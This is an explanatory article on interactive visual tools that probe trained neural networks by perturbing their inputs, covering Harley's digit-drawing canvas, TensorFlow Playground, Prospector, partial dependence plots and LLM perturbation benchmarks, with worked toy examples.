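# Interactive visual tools that test neural networks by changing their inputs

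## What it means to test a model by changing its input

An interactive probing tool is a program that lets a person change a trained neural network's input and see how its output changes. The person may change a digit drawn with a mouse, a hospital patient's lab value, one word in a sentence, or the instructions in a prompt. People use these tools to teach how networks behave, find faults in a model, and check whether it treats similar people differently. The tools described here date from 2015 onward. The early ones worked on networks that classified small images, and many recent ones work on large language models.

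The tools belong to the field of visual analytics. *Walking the Path* (Wong, Rose and colleagues, 2006) quotes the definition from a 2005 American research agenda: "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". That would cover almost any dashboard. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) gives a narrower definition, which requires automated analysis combined with interactive visualisation. In a probing tool, the automated part is the model and whatever the tool computes from the model's outputs, and the person decides what to try next.

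### A model as a function

A trained model is a function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. Each number it takes in is a feature, meaning one measured part of the input, such as a person's age or the brightness of a pixel. It returns a prediction score for each possible answer. People often read the score as a probability, but there is no guarantee that eight in ten of the cases scored 0.8 will turn out positive.

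Take a toy classifier that scores a patient's risk of diabetes from blood glucose and age. It first computes a sum,

z = (glucose − 120)/10 + (age − 50)/20,

and then squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula score = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score above 0.5 counts as "diabetic". For a 70-year-old with a glucose value of 150, z is 3 + 1 = 4 and the score is 0.98. A real network chains together a very large number of steps like this one.

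We can add a second classifier that uses only age, with z = (age − 50)/5, and test both on four patients whose diagnosis is known.

| Patient | Age | Glucose | Diagnosis | Score (glucose and age) | Score (age only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 | healthy | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 40 | 100 | healthy | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| C | 60 | 140 | diabetic | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| D | 70 | 150 | diabetic | 0.98 | 0.98 |
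| D with glucose lowered | 70 | 90 | unknown | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Both classifiers get all four real patients right, so both have an accuracy of 100%. They also give patient D the same score. But when D's glucose is lowered to 90, one classifier's score drops to 0.12 while the other's stays at 0.98. The four real patients don't reveal this difference because the older ones are also the ones with high glucose. Accuracy measures how a model does on the test data, so it doesn't show how the model responds to other inputs.

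Much larger models show the same gap. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave language models short programs and asked what each program would output for a given input. On the original inputs of a public benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 99.10%. The researchers then generated ten altered inputs for each of 684 programs and ran the programs to get the correct answers. On these inputs, GPT-5.2 scored 79.61% and Gemini 3 Pro 99.36%. GPT-5.2 was right on every input for 56% of the programs, and Gemini 3 Pro for 97%. Seeing the public questions during training would produce a drop like GPT-5.2's, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether that happened.

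In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. They altered the tasks in ways that left them solvable, such as deleting a detail from the user's request or misdescribing a tool. On one set of professional tasks, two models that had both scored 64.0 fell to 54.1 and 36.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest of the ten models on the unaltered tasks, with 88.0, but came seventh on the altered ones, with 47.0. Cruder changes, such as typos and odd spacing, lowered the accuracy of even the largest models tested in *Brittlebench* (2026) by several points.

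Benchmarks like these give a percentage over hundreds or thousands of altered cases, whereas a probing tool starts with a single case and lets a person see which edit changed the answer.

### The probing loop

The tools look different but share one procedure. The user chooses an input, say patient D, and changes something in it, such as the glucose value. Researchers call a small, deliberate change like this a perturbation, whether a user or an algorithm makes it. The tool runs the model again and shows the new score beside the old one, here 0.12 beside 0.98. The user forms a hypothesis, perhaps that this classifier depends mostly on glucose, and picks another change to test it. Restoring glucose to 150 and reducing D's age from 70 to 30 lowers the score only to 0.88, which is consistent with that hypothesis.

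The effect of a change depends on the starting case. Lowering D's glucose by ten, from 150 to 140, reduces the score from 0.98 to 0.95. The same change for a 70-year-old whose glucose is 125 reduces the score from 0.82 to 0.62. The effects differ because the curve that turns sums into scores is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Someone who tried only the first change might conclude that glucose hardly matters. Large networks compute far more complicated functions than this curve, so a result from one case is even weaker evidence about another.

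Speed matters in these tools partly because a user who has to write a script for every question will probably ask fewer questions. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) studied what people wanted from such software, and one need it identified was to test many hypotheses quickly with little or no code.

Researchers have also described how people reason while testing a model. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) uses a theory of how intelligence analysts work to divide the activity into two parts. The person probes the model to find failures, and uses those failures to revise a mental picture of how the model behaves. *What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues) gives a more detailed account for data scientists, with four phases: being surprised by an output, grouping related cases, forming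 hypotheses, and assessing them. The last phase is easy to skip because one striking example can feel like an explanation before anyone has looked for a case that contradicts it.

The loop yields facts about the model. Lowering D's glucose in the tool shows how the classifier would score an otherwise identical patient with lower glucose. It does not show whether a drug that lowered D's glucose would also lower D's risk, which is a medical question that the classifier may get wrong.

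### Three ways to observe behaviour, and three kinds of data

*Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) lists three ways to observe how inputs relate to outputs.

- **Item to outcome.** The user builds or picks a whole input, such as a photograph or a complete patient record, and looks at the model's output for it.
- **Single feature to outcome.** The user follows one feature across its range and sees how the score goes with it. Prospector, an earlier system on which Krause and Perer worked, does this for predicted disease risk.
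- **Several features to outcome.** The display relates many features at once to the score.

Their example of the last kind is Class Signatures, which handles yes-or-no features such as whether a hospital patient takes a particular drug. The system trains a classifier and keeps only the patients who score above a high cut-off or below a low one, both set by the user. It then clusters the high scorers and low scorers separately, so that each group holds patients with similar records, and ranks the drugs by how well they distinguish the groups. It groups patients this way because they can get the same score for different reasons, which a single list of important features for the whole dataset would obscure. The user learns about the model by grouping its existing outputs, without changing any patient's record, so observing a model's behaviour includes more than perturbing inputs.

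Krause and colleagues also distinguished observed cases by their source. Training data are the examples that shaped the model, so good answers on them may reflect memorisation. Held-out data are real examples kept back from training, usually to measure accuracy. Simulated data are cases that the user specifies, like the "fictional" patient whose values a Prospector user sets by dragging sliders. Simulated data were then much less common in machine learning than the other two, but Krause and colleagues thought them especially promising for probing.

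A simulated patient has no medical history to check the score against, so the diagnosis column in the last row of the table reads "unknown". The probe shows that the two classifiers disagree, but determining which of them is wrong requires outside knowledge. Spiess and colleagues avoided this problem because a computer can run an altered program to get the true output, but few subjects allow such a check. Simulated cases can also be absurd, such as a two-year-old with three grandchildren, and a model's answer to such a case may have no bearing on its use.

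### Black-box tools and tools that show internals

A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Wexler and colleagues' What-If Tool is a black-box tool that lets users edit data points and find the closest case with a different outcome. They chose this approach because people often can't access a model's internals, and a tool that doesn't need them will work with almost any model. Participants in their studies also tended to dislike writing the model-specific code that showing the internals would have required.

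Other tools also display activations, the values that a network's internal units take for a given input. For patient D, a black-box tool displays 0.98 for both toy classifiers. A tool with access to the sums would show 3 from glucose plus 1 from age in one classifier and 4 from age alone in the other, so the difference is visible before anyone changes the input. The units of a large network rarely have such clear meanings, so their activations need interpretation too. One of the main ways to interpret them is to change the input and watch how they respond.

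Krause and colleagues argued that the black-box approach might have a larger advantage, which is that it lets people understand a model without making it less accurate. If people can understand a model from its behaviour, its internals can be as complicated as accuracy requires. Many people in machine learning believed there was a trade-off between accuracy and understandability. Krause and colleagues offered their two systems as anecdotal evidence against this belief and did not claim to have refuted it. Their argument also depends on how much of a model's behaviour a person can sample, which is a tiny part for a network with many features.

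### Static explanations and TensorFlow Playground

Much work on explaining models gives the user a finished explanation to read. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, list how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Schuler (2025), in *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis*, built both into a program called SAInT and tried it on data about Titanic passengers. For a 19-year-old man in third class who died, LIME ranked passenger class and sex highest. To find the score the same man would have received in first class, someone has to change his class and run the model again. LIME itself runs the model on many altered copies of the case, but the user sees only the summary.

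For images, the counterpart is the salience map, which shades each part of a picture by its estimated influence on the output. In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey of the field, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues noted that papers on such methods seldom offered any interaction. They gave interactive experimentation its own category, for systems that let a user ask "what if?" and see the result. They divided these systems into those that let the user change the input data and those that let the user change hyperparameters, the settings that govern training.

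The best-known system of the hyperparameter kind is TensorFlow Playground, a Google web page that people easily mistake for a probing tool. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The user picks one of four artificial datasets, each a scatter of points with two features, x₁ and x₂, then sets the number of layers and units, the learning rate (how large a correction the network makes at each training step) and several other options. When the user presses "play", the network trains in the browser. Lines between units thicken as their weights grow, and a small heatmap inside each unit shows its response to all values of x₁ and x₂ in a square. The user can watch early units divide the square with straight edges and later units combine those into curved regions. The user can also see training fail, for instance after setting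 the learning rate to its maximum.

Smilkov and colleagues wanted changes to be "rapid, incremental and reversible", a standard definition of direct manipulation, and gave the page the tagline "You can't break it. We promise." Their evidence that people learn from it is informal. They mention onlookers who gasped when a network failed on a spiral-shaped dataset, and Reddit users who competed to find settings that would solve it.

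In Playground, the user changes the network and its training, whereas a probing tool tests a network that is already trained. Playground also has little need for probing, because with only two features, the output heatmap already shows the network's output for every input in the square. This quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images. No screen can show the network's output for all of them, so people try a sample of inputs.

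### Who uses the tools

In a 2018 survey, Hohman and colleagues sorted the users of deep learning visualisation into three overlapping groups by how much they knew. Model developers build and debug networks. Model users have some technical background and apply existing networks to their own problems. Non-experts, including students, mostly want to learn what a network is. The systems in the survey dealt largely with image classifiers.

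*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) covers 184 systems presented at the field's main conference between 2016 and 2025. By its approximate count, about 80% of the systems from 2016 to 2018 were only for developing models, compared with about half of those from 2022 to 2025. People who use finished models, including specialists in other fields, have become a much larger audience. Almost none of the systems let users interact through written prompts before 2022, but the practice spread rapidly after that.

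Auditors are another group, who look for harmful or unfair behaviour, often in models built by others. Wexler and colleagues at first hoped the What-If Tool would reach such people, including journalists, activists and civil society groups. They changed their minds after testing, because using the tool required a trained model and a dataset, and the people who had both were computer science students, data scientists, product managers and other machine learning practitioners.

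## Harley's digit canvas: drawing a number and watching the network respond

In 2015 Adam Harley, then at Ryerson University in Toronto, built a web page on which people draw a digit and watch a trained network classify it. The page displays all the network's nodes in layers, with the pixels of the drawing at the bottom and ten nodes for the digits 0 to 9 at the top. Harley (2015) noted in *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* that most pictures of neural networks at the time were static diagrams or showed networks too small for practical work. The page was for students of machine learning, who could use it to see how a working network responds to their own drawings.

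The user draws with a mouse or a finger on a pad that has a pen, an eraser and a "clear" button. After each stroke, the page shrinks the drawing to the size of the network's input, runs the network, and recolours every node according to its new activation. This downsampling is necessary because the pad has more pixels than the network has input nodes. It also discards fine detail, so two slightly different drawings can give the network the same input. An older tool had a pad made of very large pixels, so it had much less detail to discard. Harley kept the sharper pad because practical vision systems have the same mismatch. High-resolution images are easy to get, but a network that used all their detail would need too much computing.

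### From pixels to ten outputs

The main network on the page is a convolutional network, the usual type for classifying images in 2015. Harley trained it on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and added shifted, rotated and skewed copies of the images so that it would handle such variations better. The network classifies 99% of the digits correctly.

Convolution means applying the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. Suppose a filter is three pixels by three, with the weights −1, 2, −1 in each row. At each position, the network multiplies the nine pixels by the nine weights and adds up the results. If bright pixels count as 1 and dark ones as 0, a vertical stroke down the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while a horizontal stroke across the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, so this filter responds to vertical strokes. Each position in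 the image has its own node, which holds the filter's result there. Harley's filters are five by five, and their weights come from training.

The network then shrinks each filter's output by pooling, which divides the output into blocks of two by two nodes and keeps only the largest value in each block. If a stroke moves by one pixel and the strongest response stays inside the same block, the pooled value doesn't change.

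The last three layers are fully connected, which means that every node receives a weighted sum of all the nodes in the layer below.

| Layer | Number of nodes | What feeds each node |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | one pixel of the shrunken drawing |
| Convolution, 6 filters | 6 × 28 × 28 = 4,704 | a 5 × 5 patch of pixels |
| Pooling | 6 × 14 × 14 = 1,176 | a 2 × 2 block |
| Convolution, 16 filters | 16 × 10 × 10 = 1,600 | 5 × 5 patches of the pooled results |
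| Pooling | 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 | a 2 × 2 block |
| Fully connected | 120 | all 400 nodes below |
| Fully connected | 100 | all 120 nodes below |
| Output | 10 | all 100 nodes below |

A five-by-five filter fits into a 32-by-32 image at 28 × 28 positions, so the six filters in the first convolution layer produce 4,704 nodes. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, the six filters have only 150 weights in total. If each node had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need about 4.8 million.

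Harley's page also offers a network without convolution. It has 784 input nodes, followed by fully connected layers of 300, 100 and 10 nodes. Its accuracy was about 96%, so it made roughly four times as many errors as the convolutional network. Earlier researchers had reached about 97% with the same layers, but Harley's version did slightly better on shifted, rotated and skewed digits. Every weight in this network belongs to one pixel, so what the network learns about a stroke on the left doesn't carry over to the same stroke on the right.

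### Edges on hover, arithmetic on click

A node-link diagram draws each node as a point and each connection as a line, or edge. The fully connected network has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 connections, and drawing them all would fill the space between the layers with a solid mass of lines. Many published diagrams avoid this by replacing each layer with a plain block, which hides the individual nodes. Harley kept the nodes, and the page draws edges only when the user hovers over a node, showing just those that lead into it. This omits little information because the connections follow a regular pattern. Someone who has seen the 25 edges of one node in the first convolution layer can work out where its neighbour's edges go.

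Clicking a node shows its position and role in the network, its numerical inputs and output, and the calculation that produces the output. For a node in a convolution layer, the page also shows the image patch and the filter, so a user can check the multiplication by hand.

### Turning a "1" into a "2"

Harley thought that users would learn most from making slight changes to a drawing, and gave the example of gradually turning a "1" into a "2". The user starts with a vertical stroke, and the "1" node at the top is the brightest. As the user adds a curve at the top and a line along the bottom, and erases parts of the original stroke, the "1" node's activation falls and the "2" node's rises.

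The eraser lets users test their guesses about what the network responds to. For example, a user might suspect that the bottom line produces the "2". Many people write a "1" with a line under it, so the user can erase the curve, leave the line, and see which node is brighter. The drawing may look more like a "7" partway through, so it helps to watch all ten outputs. Because the page reruns the network after every stroke, it also shows results for half-finished digits, which are unlike the complete ones in the training data.

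Harley also designed the page for testing shifted, rotated and ambiguous digits. Convolution helps with small shifts. If a digit moves two pixels to the right, the first layer produces the same pattern two positions over, and pooling reduces that shift to one position. But the fully connected layers have a separate weight for each position, so a large shift can still change the answer.

Convolution does not help in the same way with rotation. The three-by-three filter above gives 6 for a vertical stroke and 0 for the same stroke on its side. The user also has to decide what the right answer is, since an upside-down "6" is a "9". According to Harley's project page, the networks do best with upright, centred drawings, even though they were trained on shifted and rotated images.

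The effects of moving or turning a digit are hard to isolate because the pad has no button for either. The user has to draw the digit again, and the second drawing will also differ in shape and thickness. If the output changes, any of these differences could be the cause.

The right answer for an ambiguous drawing is whichever digit the user meant to draw. Popular Science's *Gaze Inside The Mind Of Artificial Intelligence With This Neural Network Visualizer* described the network as concluding that one drawing was a 3 "(or perhaps an 8)". Two fairly bright nodes are arguably a better response to such a drawing than one very bright node.

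### What happens with a letter

Each of the ten output nodes stands for a digit, so the network has no way to label a drawing as something else. If someone draws an "A", one node will usually still be the brightest, and the page will show its digit as the first guess. The German science museum phaeno has a similar exhibit, built by the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, and its instructions suggest trying a letter. Phaeno's *Digit Recognition* explains that the network always outputs a digit because it was trained only on digits.

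The exhibit displays a probability for each digit, which can make a wrong answer look well supported. Networks commonly compute such probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the ten output nodes have the sums z₀ to z₉, the probability of digit k is

p(k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₉)).

Suppose the sum for "4" is 4 and the other nine are 0. The probability of a "4" is then 54.6/63.6, or 0.86. If the drawing instead matches every digit badly, so that the sum for "4" is −2 and the others are −6, the probability is still 0.86, because the formula depends only on the differences between the sums. The probability measures how much better "4" fits than the other digits, so it can be high even when the drawing isn't a digit. Harley doesn't call the ten outputs probabilities in his paper, but a user who looks only for the brightest node can also mistake a poor match for a good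 one.

An eleventh output for "not a digit" would help if its training examples included letters, but it might not help with a drawing of a cat.

### Response times and the "Go" button

Harley did not test whether students learn anything from the page. The paper acknowledges that a thorough evaluation would ideally be a randomised controlled trial with machine learning students, and leaves that to future work. (Other researchers have since run experiments on learning from interactive displays.) What Harley measured was speed, against three limits from the literature on human-computer interaction:

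- Up to 0.1 seconds, the response feels continuous with the user's action.
- Up to 1 second, it still feels immediate.
- Beyond 10 seconds, the user may switch to another task.

On a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7 processor, the page took 36 milliseconds on average to process a change to the drawing, well within the first limit. On an iPad 2 it took about 250 milliseconds, within the second limit. Zooming and moving around the network ran at 60 frames per second on both. These speeds are possible because the network is small. One run takes a few hundred thousand multiplications, which a browser can do without a server.

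The limits are rules of thumb. Harley's sources for them include Miller (1968), *Response Time in Man-Computer Conversational Transactions*, which argues that the acceptable delay depends on what the person is trying to do. A 2017 study of mouse use, summarised by Web Performance Calendar, found that the shortest delay participants could notice also varied from person to person, ranging from 34 to 137 milliseconds with a mean of 65. By that measure, iPad users would notice a delay on Harley's page, but many desktop users would not.

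According to UX Tigers, the website of the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, users feel that they caused an outcome when it appears within 0.1 seconds. That impression is useful in a probing tool, where users have to connect their edits to the changes those edits cause.

User testing led to a change that probably mattered more than saving milliseconds. An early version had a "Go" button that sent the finished drawing to the network, so that people could prepare a detailed drawing before seeing the result. But users didn't know what the button was for and couldn't understand why nothing happened when they had drawn a number. Harley removed it and made the page run the network after every stroke.

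### What the colours explain

For any drawing, the page lets a user look up the value of every node and the calculation that produced it. This is enough to explain what a filter does at one position, or why the first pooling layer has a quarter as many nodes as the layer below.

Explaining why a drawing came out as a "3" is much harder. The screen shows about 9,000 coloured nodes, and a bright one isn't necessarily important. A node with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.01 to the "3" output adds 0.009 to that output's sum, while a dimmer node with an activation of 0.2 and a weight of 2 adds 0.4. Hovering over the output node reveals the strengths of its 100 incoming edges, so a patient user can find the large contributions from the layer just below. Tracing them back to the pixels would mean repeating this for each earlier layer.

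A single node usually has no meaning that can be put into words. Erdem (2023) makes the standard point in the lecture slides *Deep Convolutional Networks* that no single neuron encodes everything and that groups of neurons work together. The canvas shows which nodes are active together for one drawing. To learn what a group responds to in general, the user has to try many drawings and compare the results from memory, because each new set of colours replaces the last.

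The colours can also be misleading. The page uses one colour scale throughout, so the same green represents a bright pixel at the bottom and a strongly activated node at the top. Popular Science told its readers that the green number they had drawn eventually becomes the green bit that marks the answer, but the green doesn't travel up through the network.

The phaeno exhibit instead shows visitors a salience map of their drawing, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. The same method once revealed that a classifier identified a picture of a horse by the copyright notice in it. A display of activations would have shown nodes responding to the horse and nodes responding to the notice, but not which of them determined the answer. A user with an editing tool could have found out by erasing the notice and running the classifier again.

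### Earlier tools and present teaching

Harley's page lets people change only the drawing, but a much older program, the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator (SNNS), also let them change values inside the network. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart had been developing it since 1989. Its 3D display, which the manual illustrates with a small letter-recognition network, came with a window where users could view and alter the values of units, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Overview of the 3D Network Visualization* (1995). Altering a unit is a better test of whether it matters than watching its colour. Harley considered the simulator a tool for researchers that took some expertise to use, but the University of Stuttgart's *Introduction to SNNS* (1995) recommends the graphical interface to inexperienced users as well.

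Neural Java, a set of web exercises from the Swiss university EPFL that dates from about 2000, was a forerunner of the drawing pad. It pairs each small program with questions that encourage students to experiment. *OCR with Multi-Layer Perceptrons* describes one of these programs, which has 80 input nodes, learns from only 100 digits drawn with a mouse, and then tries to classify whatever the user draws. Students could see its answers, but Harley pointed out that it showed no picture of the network.

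Andrej Karpathy released ConvNetJS in 2014. His *ConvNetJS MNIST demo* trains a convolutional network in the browser to about 99% accuracy within minutes and displays its activations layer by layer, but the images come from the dataset and users can't draw their own. Harley also objected that the display lists the layers in order without showing how their nodes connect.

Harley combined a drawing pad, visible activations and a diagram of the whole architecture for a network that does a practical job, and claims to be the first to do this for a convolutional network. Activation displays already existed, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* introduced another in June 2015, the same year as Harley's paper.

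The page is still used for teaching, and Harley lets any course or textbook include it. A computer vision lecture at Brown University (2020) used it as a demonstration between the slides on convolution and exercises on layer sizes. inf-schule's *MNIST-Datensatz (Notebook)* is part of a German online textbook for schools, whose chapter on digit recognition offers both networks, each in a flat and a 3D version. Among newer pages, Imperial College London's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)* uses the same digit task but also shows students how the filters' outputs develop from noise into patterns during training, and Transformer Explainer applies roughly the same approach to a language model.

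## Prospector: moving one feature and watching the predicted risk

A medical record can hold thousands of features, most of them numbers or codes that don't show how a model uses them. Prospector is a program that lets a data scientist move one feature at a time and watch the predicted risk change. Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) presented it in *Interacting with Predictions* at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. It is a black-box tool, so it works with any model that turns a patient's record into a score.

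*Data-Driven Healthcare*, Perer's slides about this research at IBM, describes the typical report on a predictive model as a list of the top features and their weights. Such a list might put glucose first without showing which glucose values raise the predicted risk and which lower it. The reader also can't use the list to test a hypothesis.

### Partial dependence on four patients

Prospector relies on partial dependence, a method that the statistician Jerome Friedman published in 2001. It shows what a model would predict on average if every patient had the same value for one feature. The formula is

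pdp_f(v) = (1/N) Σ pred(x_i), with feature f of every row x_i set to v.

Here N is the number of rows in the data, each row x_i holds one patient's features, and pred is the model. To compute one point on a partial dependence plot, the program copies the dataset, sets feature f to the value v in every row, runs the model on all the rows, and averages the scores. It repeats this for other values of v and joins the points into a curve.

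We can try this on the first section's toy classifier, which uses glucose and age. We keep the four patients' ages fixed and set everyone's glucose to 90, then 120, then 150.

| Patient | Age | Score at glucose 90 | Score at glucose 120 | Score at glucose 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| B | 40 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| C | 60 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| D | 70 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
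| Average | | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The averages in the bottom row make up the partial dependence plot, which rises steeply. Each patient's row gives an individual curve. For the toy classifier that uses only age, the average is 0.50 at all three glucose values, so its plot is flat. The plots differ even though the two classifiers have the same accuracy.

### Coloured bars and draggable values

Prospector shows the features as a scrollable list of bars, because a separate line chart for each one would take up a lot of room. The colours along a bar show the score at each value of that feature. When the user inspects a single patient, the colours show how that patient's score would change, and a circular label on each bar marks the patient's value. The user can drag a label to a new value and see the prediction change in real time.

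In the slides, Perer gives the example of a patient with a body mass index (BMI) of 22 and a glucose value of 160, who scores 0.95. With a BMI of 20 and a glucose value of 140, the score is 0.45. Because both features changed, the user would have to put one back to see which mattered.

Each bar also depends on where the other labels are. For patient D in the toy example, whose glucose is 150, moving age from 30 to 70 raises the score only from 0.88 to 0.98. If the user first drags D's glucose down to 90, the same range of ages gives scores from 0.02 to 0.12. The whole age bar changes from high-risk colours to low-risk ones, even though D's age is the same.

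Prospector can sort its many bars to help the user decide which ones to look at first. It can sort them by the model's own weights, if it has any, by "local importance", which is specific to the patient, or by "impactful changes", small edits that would change the score a lot. When the bars are sorted by impactful changes, a white circular label on each bar marks the suggested new value.

The definitions appear in IBM's *Identifying and ranking risk factors using trained predictive models*, a patent that Krause's website credits to the same three researchers and dates to June 2022. The program first collects every value that occurs in the database for each feature. It then copies the patient's record once for each of those values, changing only that feature, and runs the model on every copy. A database of 4,000 patients with 100 features and 50 values per feature would require 20 million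 runs, or 5,000 per patient.

Local importance depends on how much the patient's score can vary as one feature moves, with values near the recorded one counting for more than distant ones. For the impactful change, the program looks for the value x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

|pred_f(x) − pred_f(x_f)| × (1 / (σ_f √(2π))) × e^(−(x − x_f)² / (2σ_f²)).

In this formula, x_f is the patient's recorded value for feature f, pred_f(x) is the patient's score when that feature has the value x, and σ_f is the feature's standard deviation across the database. The first factor grows with the change in the score. The rest is a bell curve centred on the recorded value, so it shrinks as the edit gets larger.

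Patient D has a glucose value of 150 and a score of 0.98. The standard deviation of the four glucose values is about 25.5. We can leave out the constant 1/(σ_f √(2π)) because it is the same for every glucose value.

| Suggested glucose | New score | Change in score | Closeness weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

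Of the values that occur in the data, 100 is the best. A glucose value of 90 would lower the score further but is too far away, while 140 is close but changes the score very little. The patent also allows the program to search the continuous range between the lowest and highest observed values. The best value in that range is about 112, which gives a score of 0.55. D would remain "diabetic" because this is still above the cut-off of 0.5. The formula favours a large drop in score relative to the change in glucose, even if the drop is too small to alter the classification.

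The constant does matter if a program compares these products across features. Recording height in metres instead of centimetres makes σ_f a hundred times smaller and the product a hundred times larger, although the patients and the model are the same. Expressing every feature in standard deviations would avoid this.

The formula treats increases and decreases in the score alike. IBM also describes a version that keeps the sign, so the user can ask only for changes that lower the predicted risk.

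### The dip at the average glucose value

Krause and colleagues evaluated Prospector in a case study with a team of data scientists who were improving models that predict the onset of diabetes from electronic medical records. According to Perer's slides, the study lasted four months and involved five data scientists and data on 4,000 patients. A case study like this is good evidence that experts can find uses for a tool in their own work, but it doesn't show what the same team would have found with ordinary charts, so it is weaker evidence that they needed Prospector.

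Krause and colleagues show a plot in which the predicted risk of diabetes mostly rises with glucose, as expected, but drops to a low level at the average glucose value. Doctors would not expect someone with an average value to be at lower risk than someone slightly below it.

A histogram below the plot showed that most patients had exactly the average glucose value. Many of them had never had a glucose test. The model required a number for every feature, so the people preparing the data had filled in each missing value with the average. The average therefore represented both patients whose measured glucose was average and the far more numerous patients with no measurement.

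Suppose that 100 patients have a measured glucose value at the average and 20 of them develop diabetes, while another 900 patients have no measurement and 50 of them develop it. Once the missing values are filled in with the average, the data has 1,000 patients at that value, of whom 70, or 7%, develop the disease. If the rate is 18% just below the average and 22% just above it, a flexible model will learn a valley at the average. The valley matches the filled-in data, but it gives a patient whose glucose really is average a score of about 7% instead of 20%.

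Accuracy on held-out patients may not reveal the fault. Their records have gaps too, and if the same procedure fills them, the dip will help the model score most of the patients with filled-in values correctly. The partial dependence plot reveals the fault because people know roughly what shape the curve should have. If people don't know what to expect for a feature, an equally wrong curve might look fine.

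The dip could also mislead someone who relies on the suggested changes. If a patient's value is slightly above the average, moving it to the average is a small edit with a large effect on the score, and the formula ranks such edits highly. A common remedy is to add a yes-or-no feature that records whether the patient had the test. The model can then adjust its prediction for untested patients without changing it for tested ones.

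### Opposite effects that cancel

The average in the formula can hide large effects. Suppose a model uses a patient's blood pressure and dose of a blood pressure drug to score the risk of a fall. Raising the dose lowers the score for patients with high blood pressure but raises it for patients whose blood pressure is already low.

| Patient | Blood pressure | Score at low dose | Score at medium dose | Score at high dose |
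|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | high | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| F | high | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| G | low | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| H | low | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The partial dependence plot is a flat line at 0.5, just like the glucose plot of the toy classifier that ignores glucose. A user who sees only the average would conclude that dose doesn't affect this model's predictions, even though changing the dose can move a patient's score by 0.6.

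Drawing the individual curves solves this problem. Two lines go down and two go up, forming an X. For the toy classifier that uses only age, the curves would be four flat lines at different heights. Statisticians call this chart an individual conditional expectation plot, or ICE plot. Prospector's bars for a single patient show the same information in colour, so a user who inspected E and then G would see the difference, but one who inspected only E and F would miss it.

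Showing individual curves alongside partial dependence plots is still standard advice, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends it. The guide also suggests drawing a separate plot for each level of a second feature, such as high and low blood pressure. That works well if the user already suspects that blood pressure matters, but a dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and few people will look at them all.

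Individual curves also become hard to read when there are many of them. A chart with one line for each of 4,000 patients is mostly a solid block of ink. Britton (2019) pointed out in *VINE* that the overlapping lines can hide the unusual curves the user is looking for.

### Patients who could not exist

Partial dependence has another weakness, which individual curves share. The formula sets a feature to the same value in every row, even if that value doesn't fit the rest of the row. For example, if a model uses age and height and the data covers two children and two adults, the program computes the average prediction at 180 cm by setting everyone's height to 180 cm, including the children's.

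| Person | Age | Recorded height | Score at 180 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 100 cm | 0.9 |
| J | 7 | 120 cm | 0.9 |
| K | 30 | 170 cm | 0.1 |
| L | 40 | 180 cm | 0.1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 |

The training data contains no four-year-old who is 180 cm tall, so training did not constrain the model's score for that row. In this invented example, the score is 0.9. The plot shows an average of 0.5 at 180 cm, although the one real person of that height scores 0.1, as would any similar adult. The curve looks as smooth and reliable there as it does elsewhere.

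This happens whenever features are correlated, as they nearly always are in medical data. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, from the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, warns that the method creates "absurd data points" in such cases. An individual curve is more trustworthy near the person's recorded value. For example, the four-year-old's curve may be fine between 95 and 110 cm but meaningless at 180 cm.

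Prospector partly guards against impossible inputs. Someone has to specify which values of a feature are impossible, and the program then greys out that part of the bar. If the user drags the label there, it snaps back to the last possible value. But a limit on one feature can't rule out impossible combinations, such as a height of 180 cm and an age of four. The patent's method of using only values that occur in the database has the same gap, because both values do occur, in different people.

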